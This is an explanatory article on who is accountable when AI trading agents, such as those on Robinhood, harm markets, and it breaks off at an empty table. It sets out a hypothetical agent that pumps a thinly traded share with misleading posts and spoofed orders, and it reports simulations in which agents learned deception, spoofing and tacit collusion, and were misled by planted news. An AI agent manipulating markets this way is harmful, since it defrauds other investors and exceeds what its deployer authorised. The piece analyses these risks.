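# Accountability for AI agents that control financial assets

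## How does an AI agent come to control money, and who stands behind it?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. In 2026 several retail brokers began allowing such agents to access customer accounts, and many private investors now let software buy and sell for them. The law is unsettled on who is responsible when that trading costs other people money, partly because a customer and several firms each contribute to what the agent does.

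For decades, trading firms have run programs that place orders without anyone approving them, but those programs mostly follow rules that a programmer wrote. Most of today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, and take their goal in plain English. The model only produces text. The software around it supplies the goal and a list of tools, which are functions the model can call. The model's output names a tool and fills in the details, such as a share and a quantity. The software then runs the tool, returns the result to the model as new text, and repeats the cycle until the task is finished. An early version of *Trading with your agent*, a help page from the US brokerage app Robinhood, lists functions that fetch balances and prices, and one that simulates an order and returns warnings. It also lists the functions that let the model trade, which place an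 order or cancel one that is still open.

An AI agent can control money in two main ways. One is through an account or payment card at a financial firm, which keeps the money and lets the agent send instructions through a software connection. The other is through a crypto wallet, which does not require such a firm. Cryptocurrencies exist as entries on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Those computers accept a payment if it carries a valid signature made with the wallet's private key, a long secret number, and they do not check whether a person or a program signed it. An agent that can use the key can therefore spend whatever the wallet holds, and usually nobody can reverse the payment. Some wallets do involve a firm, which keeps the key and signs the agent's payments only within limits the customer has set.

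### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

Robinhood opened its Agentic Trading service on 27 May 2026. To use it, a customer adds the web address of Robinhood's trading connection to an AI product such as Claude or ChatGPT. The connection follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use outside services. When she authorises the link, Robinhood prompts her to open a separate account, according to its *Agentic Trading overview*, and she moves into it whatever sum she wants the agent to trade with. The agent can place orders only in that account, but it can read the balances, positions, account numbers and order history of every account she holds at the firm.

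She then gives her instructions in ordinary language. Robinhood's examples include buying $100 of a share every time its price falls 2% or more in a day, and searching news and industry reports to build a portfolio of little-known companies. She can review each order before it goes out or tell the agent to trade without her confirmation. In its launch announcement, Robinhood (2026) promised a phone notification for every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a button that disconnects the agent at any time. On the same day, the company launched a virtual credit card for agents, with a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase.

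Disconnecting an agent does not undo what it has done. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a pre-release contract for employees who tested a later version, pausing the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel orders Robinhood has already received.

Under Robinhood's published terms, the customer assumes all the risk for every order that the agent places, and she must monitor the account. Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions. It says that it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents that customers connect, and warns in the same disclosures that AI-driven strategies may move quickly and may be hard to monitor or stop in real time. By the company's own account, then, the customer may be unable to supervise the agent as the terms require.

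LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) interprets "all risk" to include civil, regulatory and even criminal violations by the agent. That is a broad interpretation, since most customers would take the phrase to mean financial losses. The employee contract is more explicit. It makes the tester fully responsible for any manipulative trading by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it", though ordinary customers may have different terms. In any case, a contract between a broker and its customer binds only those two, so it does not determine what a court will award to a third party or what the broker owes its regulators.

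On 29 September 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced a second product, Robinhood Agents, which customers set up inside the app without outside software. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can turn this requirement off. Robinhood is still rolling out the approval setting for agents that connect from outside the app, according to the comparison site Finder. It also plans a feature called Loops, which will let customers have an agent carry out the same instruction repeatedly, including overnight. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that the company does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice and likens using one to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak because the agent also places the trades.

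The number of accounts has grown quickly from zero. Customers had opened more than 70,000 by early July, The Information reported, and Robinhood's second-quarter results counted nearly 100,000 customers with over $100 million between them. The latest company figures, quoted by Finder, are about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion in trades. Chief executive Vlad Tenev said on the October earnings call that these accounts held over $250 million, according to 金融界's Chinese transcript, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,250 per customer, and less than 0.1% of the nearly $400 billion that Robinhood holds for all its customers.

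Most of this is still experimental. A Robinhood vice-president told The Information that some customers use the agent mainly for research, while others have it compete against their own trading or another agent. Robinhood's announcement reports nearly 30 million uses of its tools a day. Roberts describes these as transactions by agents, but looking up a share price also counts as a use.

Other firms offer similar services. Webull also lets customers bring their own agent and, according to Finder, supports futures and event contracts, which Robinhood's agents cannot yet trade. Roberts also lists eToro and the crypto exchange Coinbase, which launched "Coinbase for Agents" in June, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*. SoFi keeps the AI inside its own app. Roberts says Public allows outside agents, but Finder says it does not. Crowdfund Insider found no comparable service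 at older brokers such as Schwab and E*TRADE, and attributed this to caution about risk and regulation.

### What "autonomous" can mean

People call an agent autonomous for three different reasons, and an agent can have one of these properties without the others.

An AI agent may choose its own actions. If it is told to make money, it decides which share to trade, when and how. Robinhood's example instruction, to buy $100 after every 2% fall, leaves the agent almost nothing to decide, although it can carry out the instruction for months with no one watching.

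An agent may be set to act without approval, but this setting is a poor indicator of how much the agent decides. Even with approvals switched on, an agent can devise an entire strategy and then wait for a person to approve each order on a phone.

Finally, an agent may run where nobody can switch it off. It can have this kind of autonomy if it holds its own wallet key and runs on computers outside its maker's control. Some of these agents have no identifiable owner. If an agent trades through a brokerage account, the customer can disconnect it and the broker can close the account.

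Each property weakens a different claim against the people behind the agent. If the agent chose the method, they can say they did not foresee it. If no one approved the trade, no one can be blamed for reviewing it and letting it pass. But if there was an off switch, somebody could have stopped the conduct once it began, and has to explain why they did not.

### The parties and what each controls

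Five parties stand between an instruction such as "make money" and a completed trade.

| Party | In Robinhood's May 2026 product | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer: the company that trained the AI model | Anthropic or OpenAI, for example | How the model tends to behave, what it refuses to do, whether it stays available |
| Agent builder: whoever added instructions, memory and tools to the model | The maker of the AI app, or a customer who assembles an agent herself | What the agent remembers and which outside services it can use |
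| Deployer: the person or firm that sets the agent to work and gives it money | The customer | The goal, the sum at stake, the approval setting, disconnection |
| Platform: the broker, exchange or wallet provider that carries the agent's orders or payments to the market | Robinhood | The account, the permitted types of order and asset, the connection itself |
| Trading venue: the place where buy and sell orders meet | The exchanges and trading firms that receive Robinhood's orders | The rules for matching orders and, at an exchange, the power to halt trading |

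One company or person can fill several of these roles. Anthropic is the model developer for Claude's desktop app and, for the most part, the agent builder too. A customer who writes her own instructions and adds her own tools is both a builder and a deployer, though she may not think of herself as a builder.

Robinhood's role changed between May and September. In the first product, it supplied the account and the connection, and someone else made the agent. The employee contract describes the in-app agent as an outside company's model (Anthropic's, during the test) combined with tools, skills and memory. Robinhood provides the tools and skills and operates the whole agent, which makes it an agent builder by function. It still disclaims authorship of what the agent writes because the outside model generates the output. Finder reports that Robinhood's disclaimer of control and supervision also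 applies to the in-app agents, though that disclaimer was easier to accept when customers brought their own agents.

The parties also have different stakes in how much the agent trades. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and instead earns money from trading firms that pay for its customers' orders. More trading can therefore mean more revenue for Robinhood, while the customer or the AI provider bears the cost of running an outside model, as The Information points out. Other companies are also joining the chain. Robinhood lets customers buy add-ons for their agents, including one that detects stocks going viral on social media.

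### An invented case: Dana's agent

In this hypothetical case, a private investor named Dana opens an agentic account at a broker, deposits $50,000 and tells her agent to earn as much as it lawfully can. She leaves trade approvals off. One company trained the model, another built the agent and a third runs the brokerage. The agent can also post on social media through a tool unconnected to the broker.

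The agent spends $40,000 on 10,000 shares of a company at $4.00 each. So few of the company's shares trade on a normal day that modest orders can move the price. The agent posts optimistic messages about the company. It also places buy orders and cancels them before anyone can sell to it, to make demand look stronger than it is. Its remaining $10,000 can back orders for only about 2,000 shares at a time, but that may be enough to move this stock. The price rises, the agent sells all its shares at an average of $5.10, and Dana gains $11,000.

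Other investors meanwhile buy 350,000 shares at $5.10. The price then falls to $3.90, so they lose $1.20 a share, or $420,000 in all, about 38 times what Dana made. Her agent sold them at most 10,000 of these shares. They bought the rest from other shareholders, who happened to sell before the price fell and may not have known of Dana.

Those investors suffered market harm, which is loss to other participants in a market or damage to its prices and trading conditions. It does not include the deployer's own losses. If the agent had lost Dana's $50,000, her dispute would be with the broker or the agent's builder, and it would start with the terms she accepted. The risk warnings in Robinhood's disclosures mainly cover that situation. The buyers at $5.10 accepted no terms about her agent, did not know it was trading, and may never find out. Dana is the person best placed to notice what the agent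 did, but she has made money and has no reason to report it.

The people and firms behind an agent may be accountable, liable or morally responsible for what it does. Accountability is an obligation to explain conduct to someone who is entitled to judge it and impose consequences. An agent may be able to record its reasons for every order, but that record makes nobody accountable unless a person or firm has to answer for it. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, regardless of the law.

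Any of these can exist without the others. Dana's broker might have to explain its controls to a regulator and still owe the investors nothing. A firm might have to pay under a rule that applies regardless of fault, and deserve no blame. A model developer that knew its model tended to talk up shares, and didn't disclose it, might deserve a good deal of blame even if no court could order it to pay. Dana asked for lawful profit and never mentioned messages or cancelled orders, but she also gave software $50,000 and a goal with no upper limit, and did not ask to see what it was doing.

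## How can an agent told only to make money harm a market?

A trading program can harm other people just because its target leaves out something that matters to them, even if the program works correctly and nobody intends harm. The best-documented example involved a program far simpler than today's AI agents.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' report and adds its own study of the trading records.

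At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

Volume was a poor measure of demand, because a market can be busy when hardly anyone wants to buy and hold. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought the first contracts and then traded many of them back and forth among themselves. Each resale counted as volume, so a contract that changed hands ten times allowed the program to sell almost one more. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) points out that the program's selling raised the volume, which made the program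 sell faster.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers' waiting orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. CNNMoney (2010) reported that the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion of market value. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the E-mini's last drop was 12.75 points in about half a second, as several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts.

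That fall set off an automatic safeguard, which stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by 3:08 the price was almost back where it had started. Individual shares took longer to settle. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades filled orders from ordinary customers, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades.

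The program was not the only cause. Investors were already nervous about European debt, and in 2015 US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large deceptive orders in the same contract on the day of the crash. The firms that normally stand between buyers and sellers also had little capacity to absorb such a sale. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts. High-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell, but *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) concludes that they made the crash worse, though they did not start it.

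The program did what its owner had asked, and it didn't learn or choose a strategy. The regulators' report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), concluded that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements, especially if the program ignores prices. A person selling by hand would probably have noticed that the buyers had gone.

### Trading programs that learn to hold back

Dana's instruction, to earn as much as is lawful, leaves the method to the agent. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested trading programs that had to find their own method through reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and reward. The programs could not communicate, but they still earned more than they would have by competing, at the expense of everyone else in the market.

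The simulated market trades a new asset in every period. Two traders know exactly what the asset will be worth at the end of the period. Three other kinds of participant do not:

- Noise traders buy and sell at random.
- Inattentive investors buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth today.
- A market maker, who sets the price and takes the other side of leftover orders, sees the combined orders of the informed and noise traders but cannot tell who sent which.

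When the informed traders buy more, they push the price closer to the asset's true value and earn less profit on each unit. In a simplified example without noise, the asset is worth $12 more than its average value, and the price starts at that average and rises by $1 for each unit the two traders buy.

| Units bought | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
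| 4 each (competition) | $8 | $16 | $16 |
| 3 each (restraint) | $6 | $18 | $18 |
| 4 by the first, 3 by the second | $7 | $20 | $15 |

Two agents both do better if they limit their buying, but each is tempted to buy more while the other holds back. People usually solve this problem by agreeing to limit their buying, but competition law forbids such agreements.

The programs had no means of agreeing. Each could see the asset's current value, its value in the previous period and the previous price, but not the other trader's orders. Nor did it have any description of how the market worked. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from every possible order in every situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

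new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

The forgetting rate, α, sets how much weight the latest result gets; the main experiments used 0.01. The discount factor, ρ, sets how much future profit counts, and was 0.95. At first the program mostly tries orders at random, but over time it increasingly picks the order with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues ran each version of the market 1,000 times, continuing each run until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods.

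#### Punishment triggered by the price

When noise was low and many investors were inattentive, the traders learned to hold back and to retaliate. Dou and colleagues forced one trader to place an oversized order for one period. That trader made more money, the other lost, and the price moved further than usual. In the next period both traded aggressively and both lost. They then drifted back to restraint. A large enough outside price shock had the same effect, but small shocks caused no reaction.

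Neither program understood this as punishment. Early on, when both were trading at random, large orders had the highest estimated profit in every situation. Both therefore placed large orders, which moved the price a long way, and their tables came to show low profits after large price moves. The estimates for large orders in a calm market then fell too, because those orders led to large price moves. Eventually small orders had the higher estimate in a calm market, and both programs settled on them.

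The strongest evidence for this explanation is a further test in which the programs no longer received the previous price. Their excess profits fell to zero, whereas losing that information should have made little difference if they had simply been trading cautiously.

With the price visible, the two traders earned about 10% more than competing traders would have, which is roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. Each made about 54 in the model's units of money, and the inattentive investors lost about 108. Most of that loss would have occurred without collusion, because traders who know an asset's value profit from those who do not. Competing traders would have made about 49 each, so the collusion itself cost the other participants roughly 10.

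#### A learning bias against bold orders

When random orders dominated the market, each trader could infer little from the previous price about what the other had done, and the retaliation disappeared. The traders still earned more than competing traders would have, because they had dropped aggressive strategies after bad luck and never tried them again.

An example shows how the update rule does this. Suppose a bold order makes $30 or loses $10 with equal probability, for an average of $10, while a cautious order always makes $8. Suppose also that future periods are ignored, α is 0.5, and the program starts with correct estimates of $10 and $8. The program chooses the bold order. If it loses, the new estimate is half of $10 plus half of −$10, which is zero. The program then switches to the cautious order, because its estimate is still $8. The estimate of zero can be corrected only if the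 program tries the bold order again in a random experiment.

Good luck has no such lasting effect. A win raises the estimate to $20, so the program places the bold order again, and one loss then lowers the estimate to $5. Sooner or later, a run of bad luck makes the program stop placing the bold order, even though it is the better choice on average. If α is 0.01, the first loss lowers the estimate only to $9.80, and it would take eleven straight losses from the start to push it below $8. This fits Dou and colleagues' finding that the bias weakens when α is very close to zero.

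A trader that drops bold orders alone earns less, but when both traders drop them, the price moves less and both earn more, as in the table. In this noisy market, each trader again earned about 54, while the inattentive investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. Dou and colleagues also report that either kind of collusion makes the market less liquid, meaning that it is harder to trade without moving the price, and leaves prices further from the asset's true value.

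### Is it collusion, and does it happen in real markets?

Aaron Brown, a columnist, rejects the word "collusion". In *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than competing traders would and if each could make a short-term gain, at the others' expense, by departing from the shared behaviour.

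Brown's objection works better against the learning bias than against the price-triggered punishment. In the noisy market, neither trader responds to the other. Both make the same mistake of trading too timidly, and "collusion" is an odd word for that. In the quiet market, each trader holds back because breaking that restraint triggers punishment, which is how a cartel holds together. The people on the other side of the trades lose money in both cases. Whether the law forbids any of it is a separate question.

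A more serious doubt is whether the result would hold outside the simulation. Runs took from about 20 million to about 50 billion periods to settle. At one trade a second, even the shortest would take more than three years of trading days, and real market conditions would change many times in that time. A firm could train its programs in a simulator first, but the simulator would have to resemble the market closely. Real markets also have far more than two informed traders, and in the quiet market, collusion weakened as the number of traders rose from four to nine.

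Better algorithms might end the learning bias as well. In the noisy market, a trader with a lower forgetting rate could profit from a cruder rival, so each had a reason to lower its own rate. Dou and colleagues address this with an experiment in which the programs also learned their own forgetting rates. Both programs settled on high rates, which kept them crude and profitable. But they were still choosing among versions of one simple method, and a trading firm can replace the method altogether.

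Evidence from live financial markets is thin. Dou and colleagues mention that Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said that machines in high-frequency trading were already cooperating without human input, but his remark is not a measurement. They also cite research on German petrol stations, where pricing software appears to have led to higher prices. This is evidence that algorithms can weaken competition, but a petrol station has a handful of local rivals who all display their prices, while a trader in a busy share faces thousands of anonymous ones.

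### An agent that can post messages

Dana's agent had a social media tool as well as a brokerage account. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated an agent with both. The simulated market replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one fund on five days. About every 30 seconds, a reinforcement-learning agent chose one number for how many shares to buy or sell and another for the mood of a post about the share, from extremely negative to extremely positive. An LLM then wrote the post. The agent's only goal was to increase the value of its holdings, and it had no information about what either number did.

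About once a minute, a second trader read a sample of posts. It used another language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Byrd compared runs in which the agent's posts reached this trader with runs in which the agent could only trade.

With posting, the agent's average profit rose by about half, from $533 to $803 a day. Byrd concludes that it had learned to influence the second trader for its own benefit. Some of its posts were false. One described 10,000 shares "being unloaded in a matter of minutes", though no such sale had happened. The same post accused other traders of a pump and dump, which means talking up a share to sell it.

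The figures support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. Profits varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation above $1,500 for most of the shares. If the runs are independent, a rise of $270 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could explain it. The second trader's average daily loss grew by 14%, but this was only about $2.50, from $17.30 to $19.75. Nearly all of the agent's extra profit must have come from elsewhere, mainly from trading against the replayed orders, which came from a historical record and could not react. Byrd also measured these profits on the data the agent had trained on. When an earlier version without posts traded on new data, its profit averaged only about $20.

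The experiment does show that an agent can learn to mislead people without being told to. If an agent can post and its only reward is profit, training will favour misleading posts when they are profitable. Byrd reports a similar result from 2022 for spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before they are carried out. In a simulation where other traders watched the list of waiting orders, a learning agent discovered that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. Dana's agent used both misleading posts and spoofing.

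#### When an outsider supplies the false news

An agent that trades on what it reads can also be deceived. Someone who owns rarely traded shares could publish a false report, wait for agents to buy, and sell to them at the higher price. The agents' owners would lose money, and so would anyone else who bought during the rise that the agents' orders helped cause. Byrd's second trader had this weakness because it treated every post as true.

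Robinhood's suggested search for little-known companies and its add-on for viral shares both direct agents towards stocks where a false story is easy to plant and a small amount of buying moves the price.

Real markets have reacted to false news. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell by about 1% for a few minutes. Many observers blamed programs that traded on headlines. An LLM agent might do better, because it can check a report against other sources before it trades. But it can also read much more material, including pages that an attacker has written for it.

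### Markets made up of language models

The programs in these experiments learned from repeated trading, which an LLM agent like Dana's usually does not do. It starts with what its model learned from text, including descriptions of how people have manipulated markets. Researchers have therefore begun to test LLMs in the laboratory markets that economists built for human subjects.

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. The experiment uses a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices and a trade takes place when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. Most stock exchanges work this way. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each knew only their own limit, the most they could pay or the least they could accept. In theory, the price should settle at $2.00, with six trades in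 each round. Smith's human traders came close to that within five rounds.

Struski and colleagues filled each market with copies of a single model, told every copy to maximise its profit, and ran each market ten times. These were the results in the fifth and last round:

| Traders | Average price | Typical distance of prices from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
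| GPT-5.4-mini | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent at a time. GPT-5.4 waited longest, usually until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed, and many rounds ended before profitable trades could take place. In the fourth round, its markets achieved only 36% of the possible gains. Aldridge recalls a 1993 study in which traders who bid at random, but never at a loss, did almost as well as people. The GPT-5.4 markets thus did poorly because each agent pursued the last cent of its own profit, not because the agents lacked intelligence.

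Missed trades are a milder harm than a crash or a pump and dump. Nobody is deceived, but people who would have gained from a trade do not get one, and the price becomes a less reliable guide to value. The rounds were limited to 300 turns, so longer rounds might have produced more trades. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

The same study complicates the evidence that LLMs collude. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied LLMs in double auctions and treated prices above the competitive level, together with repeated one-cent cuts by sellers, as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues saw the same one-cent steps from both buyers and sellers, and the average price in the last GPT-5.4 round was below $2.00, which would not benefit colluding sellers. If LLMs do not reach the competitive price even when they act separately, a high price is poor evidence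 of collusion.

LLMs also do not necessarily repeat human mistakes. Henning and colleagues (2025) placed them in a type of experiment in which human traders regularly create bubbles, bidding an asset far above its known value before the price collapses. The models mostly kept the price close to that value. But traders in that experiment knew what the asset was worth, whereas Dana's agent exploited the uncertainty investors have about the value of a small company.

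### Many agents, one model

Agents can move a price together without deceiving anyone or responding to each other. If thousands of them run on the same model and read the same news, they may reach the same conclusion at the same moment. Although each order is small and reasonable, the combined effect can resemble that of one very large trader who ignores the price.

Suppose a tenth of Robinhood's roughly 200,000 agentic accounts put all their money, about $1,250 each, into one company's shares and sold them on the same news. Their sell orders would total $25 million, 500 times what Dana deposited. The market for a large company's shares would absorb that easily. But the price of a share as thinly traded as the one Dana's agent chose would collapse, and it would be hard to say which of the 20,000 customers had caused it.

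Some experimental evidence suggests that copies of a model behave alike. In the GPT-5.4 markets, when the other side had made the first offer, agents opened at exactly their own limit, a price that would earn them no profit, in all but one case. Henning and colleagues also found that LLMs' strategies varied less than people's. Differences in customers' instructions, models and tools would reduce this similarity. How much they would reduce it in a real market is unknown, because outsiders cannot see which orders come from agents, let alone which model produced them.

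Shared models could also make collusion easier. In their main experiments, Dou and colleagues gave all the traders the same algorithm, which they describe as helpful to collusion but not essential. Traders with different forgetting rates still earned excess profits. They compare a widely used foundation model, a general model on which many firms build their products, to a supplier at the centre of a cartel, through which competitors coordinate without direct contact. The comparison is suggestive, but a model developer has not organised a cartel just because its customers happen to trade alike.

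In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that firms using similar AI could take similar positions and make a shock worse by reacting in the same way. It also warned that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and then act to make it more likely.

No one is known to have observed what the second warning describes. Neither Dou and colleagues nor Byrd tested for it, although their programs did learn that an action now could lead to a more profitable situation later, which is one of the necessary abilities. An agent would also need enough money or influence to disturb the market, and enough experience of such episodes to learn from them. Large trading firms come closest to meeting both conditions, since they have the capital and can train their models on simulated crises. A retail agent could not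 move the S&P 500, but it needs only a few thousand dollars to disturb the price of a share that hardly anyone trades.

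## Is anyone morally responsible for harm that nobody intended?

Dana asked her agent to make a lawful profit, and the firms behind it wanted customers. None of them intended to deceive the people who bought shares at $5.10. Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap if someone seems to deserve blame for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for being blameworthy. They disagree about whether such gaps exist and how much they would matter.

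### Matthias's argument

The term dates from 2004, when Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to hold responsible. The argument has three steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The maker and the operator of a learning machine can neither predict nor control its particular actions.
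3. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for those actions.

An operator has control over an ordinary machine because she can learn from its instructions what it will do. In Matthias's example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down the house in normal use, and the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because candles are not supposed to explode. But no manufacturer can list in the instructions what a machine will do after it has changed its own behaviour.

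Matthias then imagines an office lift that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, at great financial cost. The manufacturer built the lift properly but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error is also bound to make some mistakes.

Dana's case fits the second step well. She did not know which share the agent had picked or that it was spoofing. The model developer had probably never heard of her or the company. Unlike the instructions for a candle, her broker's terms assign her the risk without describing what the agent will do.

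Matthias blames the loss of control mainly on learning during use. The lift learns this way, but an LLM agent like hers usually does not retrain itself as it trades. Even so, nobody can predict its choices by inspecting the model, and those choices depend on news and prices that did not exist when the developer trained it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that complicated systems can create responsibility gaps even if they do not learn.

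### Foreseeing a kind of harm

The first step of the argument sets too strict a condition for blame. A driver who races through a village at night does not know whether he will hit a pedestrian, or which one. He is to blame because he could foresee that kind of accident and took the risk anyway. Negligence law applies a similar test.

In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistical foresight does not settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, that is no guarantee against errors. But blame for taking a risk requires only that the risk was serious enough to call for precautions.

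Suppose one agent in 10,000 would deceive other investors as Dana's did. Dana could reasonably consider the risk remote. A broker with 200,000 such accounts should expect about 20 cases, and $8.4 million in losses if each is as costly as hers. The broker can't foresee the particular trades any better than Dana can, but it has far more reason to watch for this kind of deception.

Specialists could have foreseen this kind of harm. Misleading posts and spoofing are old tricks, and Byrd's simulations suggest that agents rewarded only for profit can discover both. A developer or agent builder ought to know that. Dana may not have known it, but she was aware that she wasn't watching the agent.

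A similar reply applies to control. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* describes an argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that a military commander who uses an autonomous weapon may have no control over a particular harm, but does control the risk of harm. Dana could not control each order either, but she decided how much money the agent had and whether to review its trades, and she could have told it not to post about shares it owned.

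### Is deploying the agent the blameworthy act?

Even if nobody chose the deception, somebody may still deserve blame for an earlier choice. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling risky lifts without a proper warning, but treats that as a separate matter. He also argues that society cannot do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot explore planets or control traffic. That argument does not excuse Dana, who could have bought an index fund or left the approvals on.

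Peter Königs goes furthest in tracing the harm to earlier choices. *Responsibility Gaps*, Da Silva's 2024 survey of the debate, reports that Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage" because, in his view, harm from AI results from recklessness or malice by the people who develop or use it. Danaher had already rejected such a blanket rule in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He argues that we do not call the makers of other useful devices reckless whenever someone misuses one, and that some behaviour is beyond what a designer could expect.

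Blame for unintended harm plausibly depends on the precautions people took. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which sometimes collapse even when everyone involved took reasonable care. They argue that society can accept such accidents if a technology reduces the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming what is in dispute, because engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but it is unclear how far anyone can set similar standards for AI.

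The objection is a good one in difficult cases, such as deciding how much testing a developer owes the public. It matters less for Dana, because some precautions would have taken almost no effort. She could have forbidden posts about her own shares or looked through the agent's cancelled orders once a week. The comparison with bridges also fails because people who cross a bridge benefit from it, while the investors who bought at $5.10 gained nothing from Dana's agent.

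Dana therefore deserves some blame for carelessness, which is less serious than fraud. A human adviser who had posted the same messages and placed the same orders would deserve blame for deceiving people. If there is a gap in Dana's case, it is the difference between the blame she deserves and the blame that adviser would deserve.

### What would count as a real gap

Da Silva defines a responsibility gap as a case where we strongly intuit that a certain amount of responsibility is called for, but cannot assign that much to anyone under the leading theories. A gap can therefore exist even when several people are partly to blame. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap if people did what they reasonably could to limit the damage, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to answer for the weather.

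Himmelreich has a stricter test, which Da Silva also discusses. A gap exists only if:

- something that can act in at least a minimal sense, unlike a storm, did the harm;
- no one is responsible for it;
- a human being who had done the same thing would be responsible.

The last condition rules out much market harm. Few people would blame a person who decided, without any agreement, to trade as cautiously as Dou and colleagues' programs learned to, even though other investors would lose money as a result. Nor would they blame someone who sold a share on bad news at the same moment as thousands of others. But a person who did what Dana's agent did would clearly deserve blame.

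Whether Dana's case contains a gap then depends on whether anyone is responsible. There would be a gap if the agent had deceived investors even though Dana had banned the posts and reviewed every order, the builder and developer had tested for deception and found none, and the broker had watched for suspicious orders. In the actual case, Dana reviewed nothing. Himmelreich would probably say there is no gap, because her control over the risk makes her responsible. On Da Silva's definition, a smaller gap may remain, because the deception seems to call for more blame than carelessness does.

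### Many hands

Each person's share of the blame can also be small because many people contributed to the harm, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. Da Silva retells the philosopher Philip Pettit's case of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in March 1987, when nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify any individual seriously enough at fault for a fitting penalty.

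In Dana's case, the developer supplied a model that would mislead people in order to reach a goal. The builder let it both trade and post, the broker let it buy a thinly traded share, and Dana left approvals off. The scheme might have failed if any one of the four had chosen differently, yet each choice looks minor on its own. Danaher expects blame to be divided further inside the firms, where large teams build the product and no individual controls the result.

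*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes separate concepts for two difficulties here, one for the difficulty of finding out who is to blame and another for a misalignment of control. The investors certainly face the first, since they do not know that Dana exists. An investigation could solve that problem, but it would not help if every contribution really were too small for blame.

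However, someone who contributed only a little to a harm may still be seriously at fault. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, borrows the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not divided like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If the developer knew that its model tended to deceive people for profit and released it anyway, the carelessness of Dana and the broker would not excuse the developer.

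### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the single term covers at least four problems. They arise for different parties in Dana's case.

| Gap | What goes wrong | Where it arises in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
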